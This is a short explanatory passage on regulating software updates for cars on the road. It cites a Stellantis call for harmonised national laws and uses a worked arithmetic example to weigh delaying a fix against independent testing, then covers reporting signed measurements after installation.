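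Manufacturers also worry about delay, because cars in a country keep a fault until that country permits the update that fixes it. In 2021 Zastrow, of the carmaker Stellantis, called for harmonised national laws so that manufacturers could update cars already on the road even when the update affects an approval.

Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, and release 7 makes a dangerous error once per million kilometres. That is five errors a day, so delaying release 8, which fixes the problem, for a 30-day independent test would allow 150 more. If release 8 had a 2% chance of containing a new fault that the test would find, and that fault would otherwise cause 10,000 errors before a recall, the test would prevent 200 errors on average and justify the delay. At a 1% chance, it would prevent only 100, and the delay would do more harm than good. An authority could therefore reasonably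 approve an urgent correction quickly but require a full test for a new planner.

A duty to report signed measurements after installation would not delay any correction. The protected hardware and servers would cost money, and older cars might not be able to comply.
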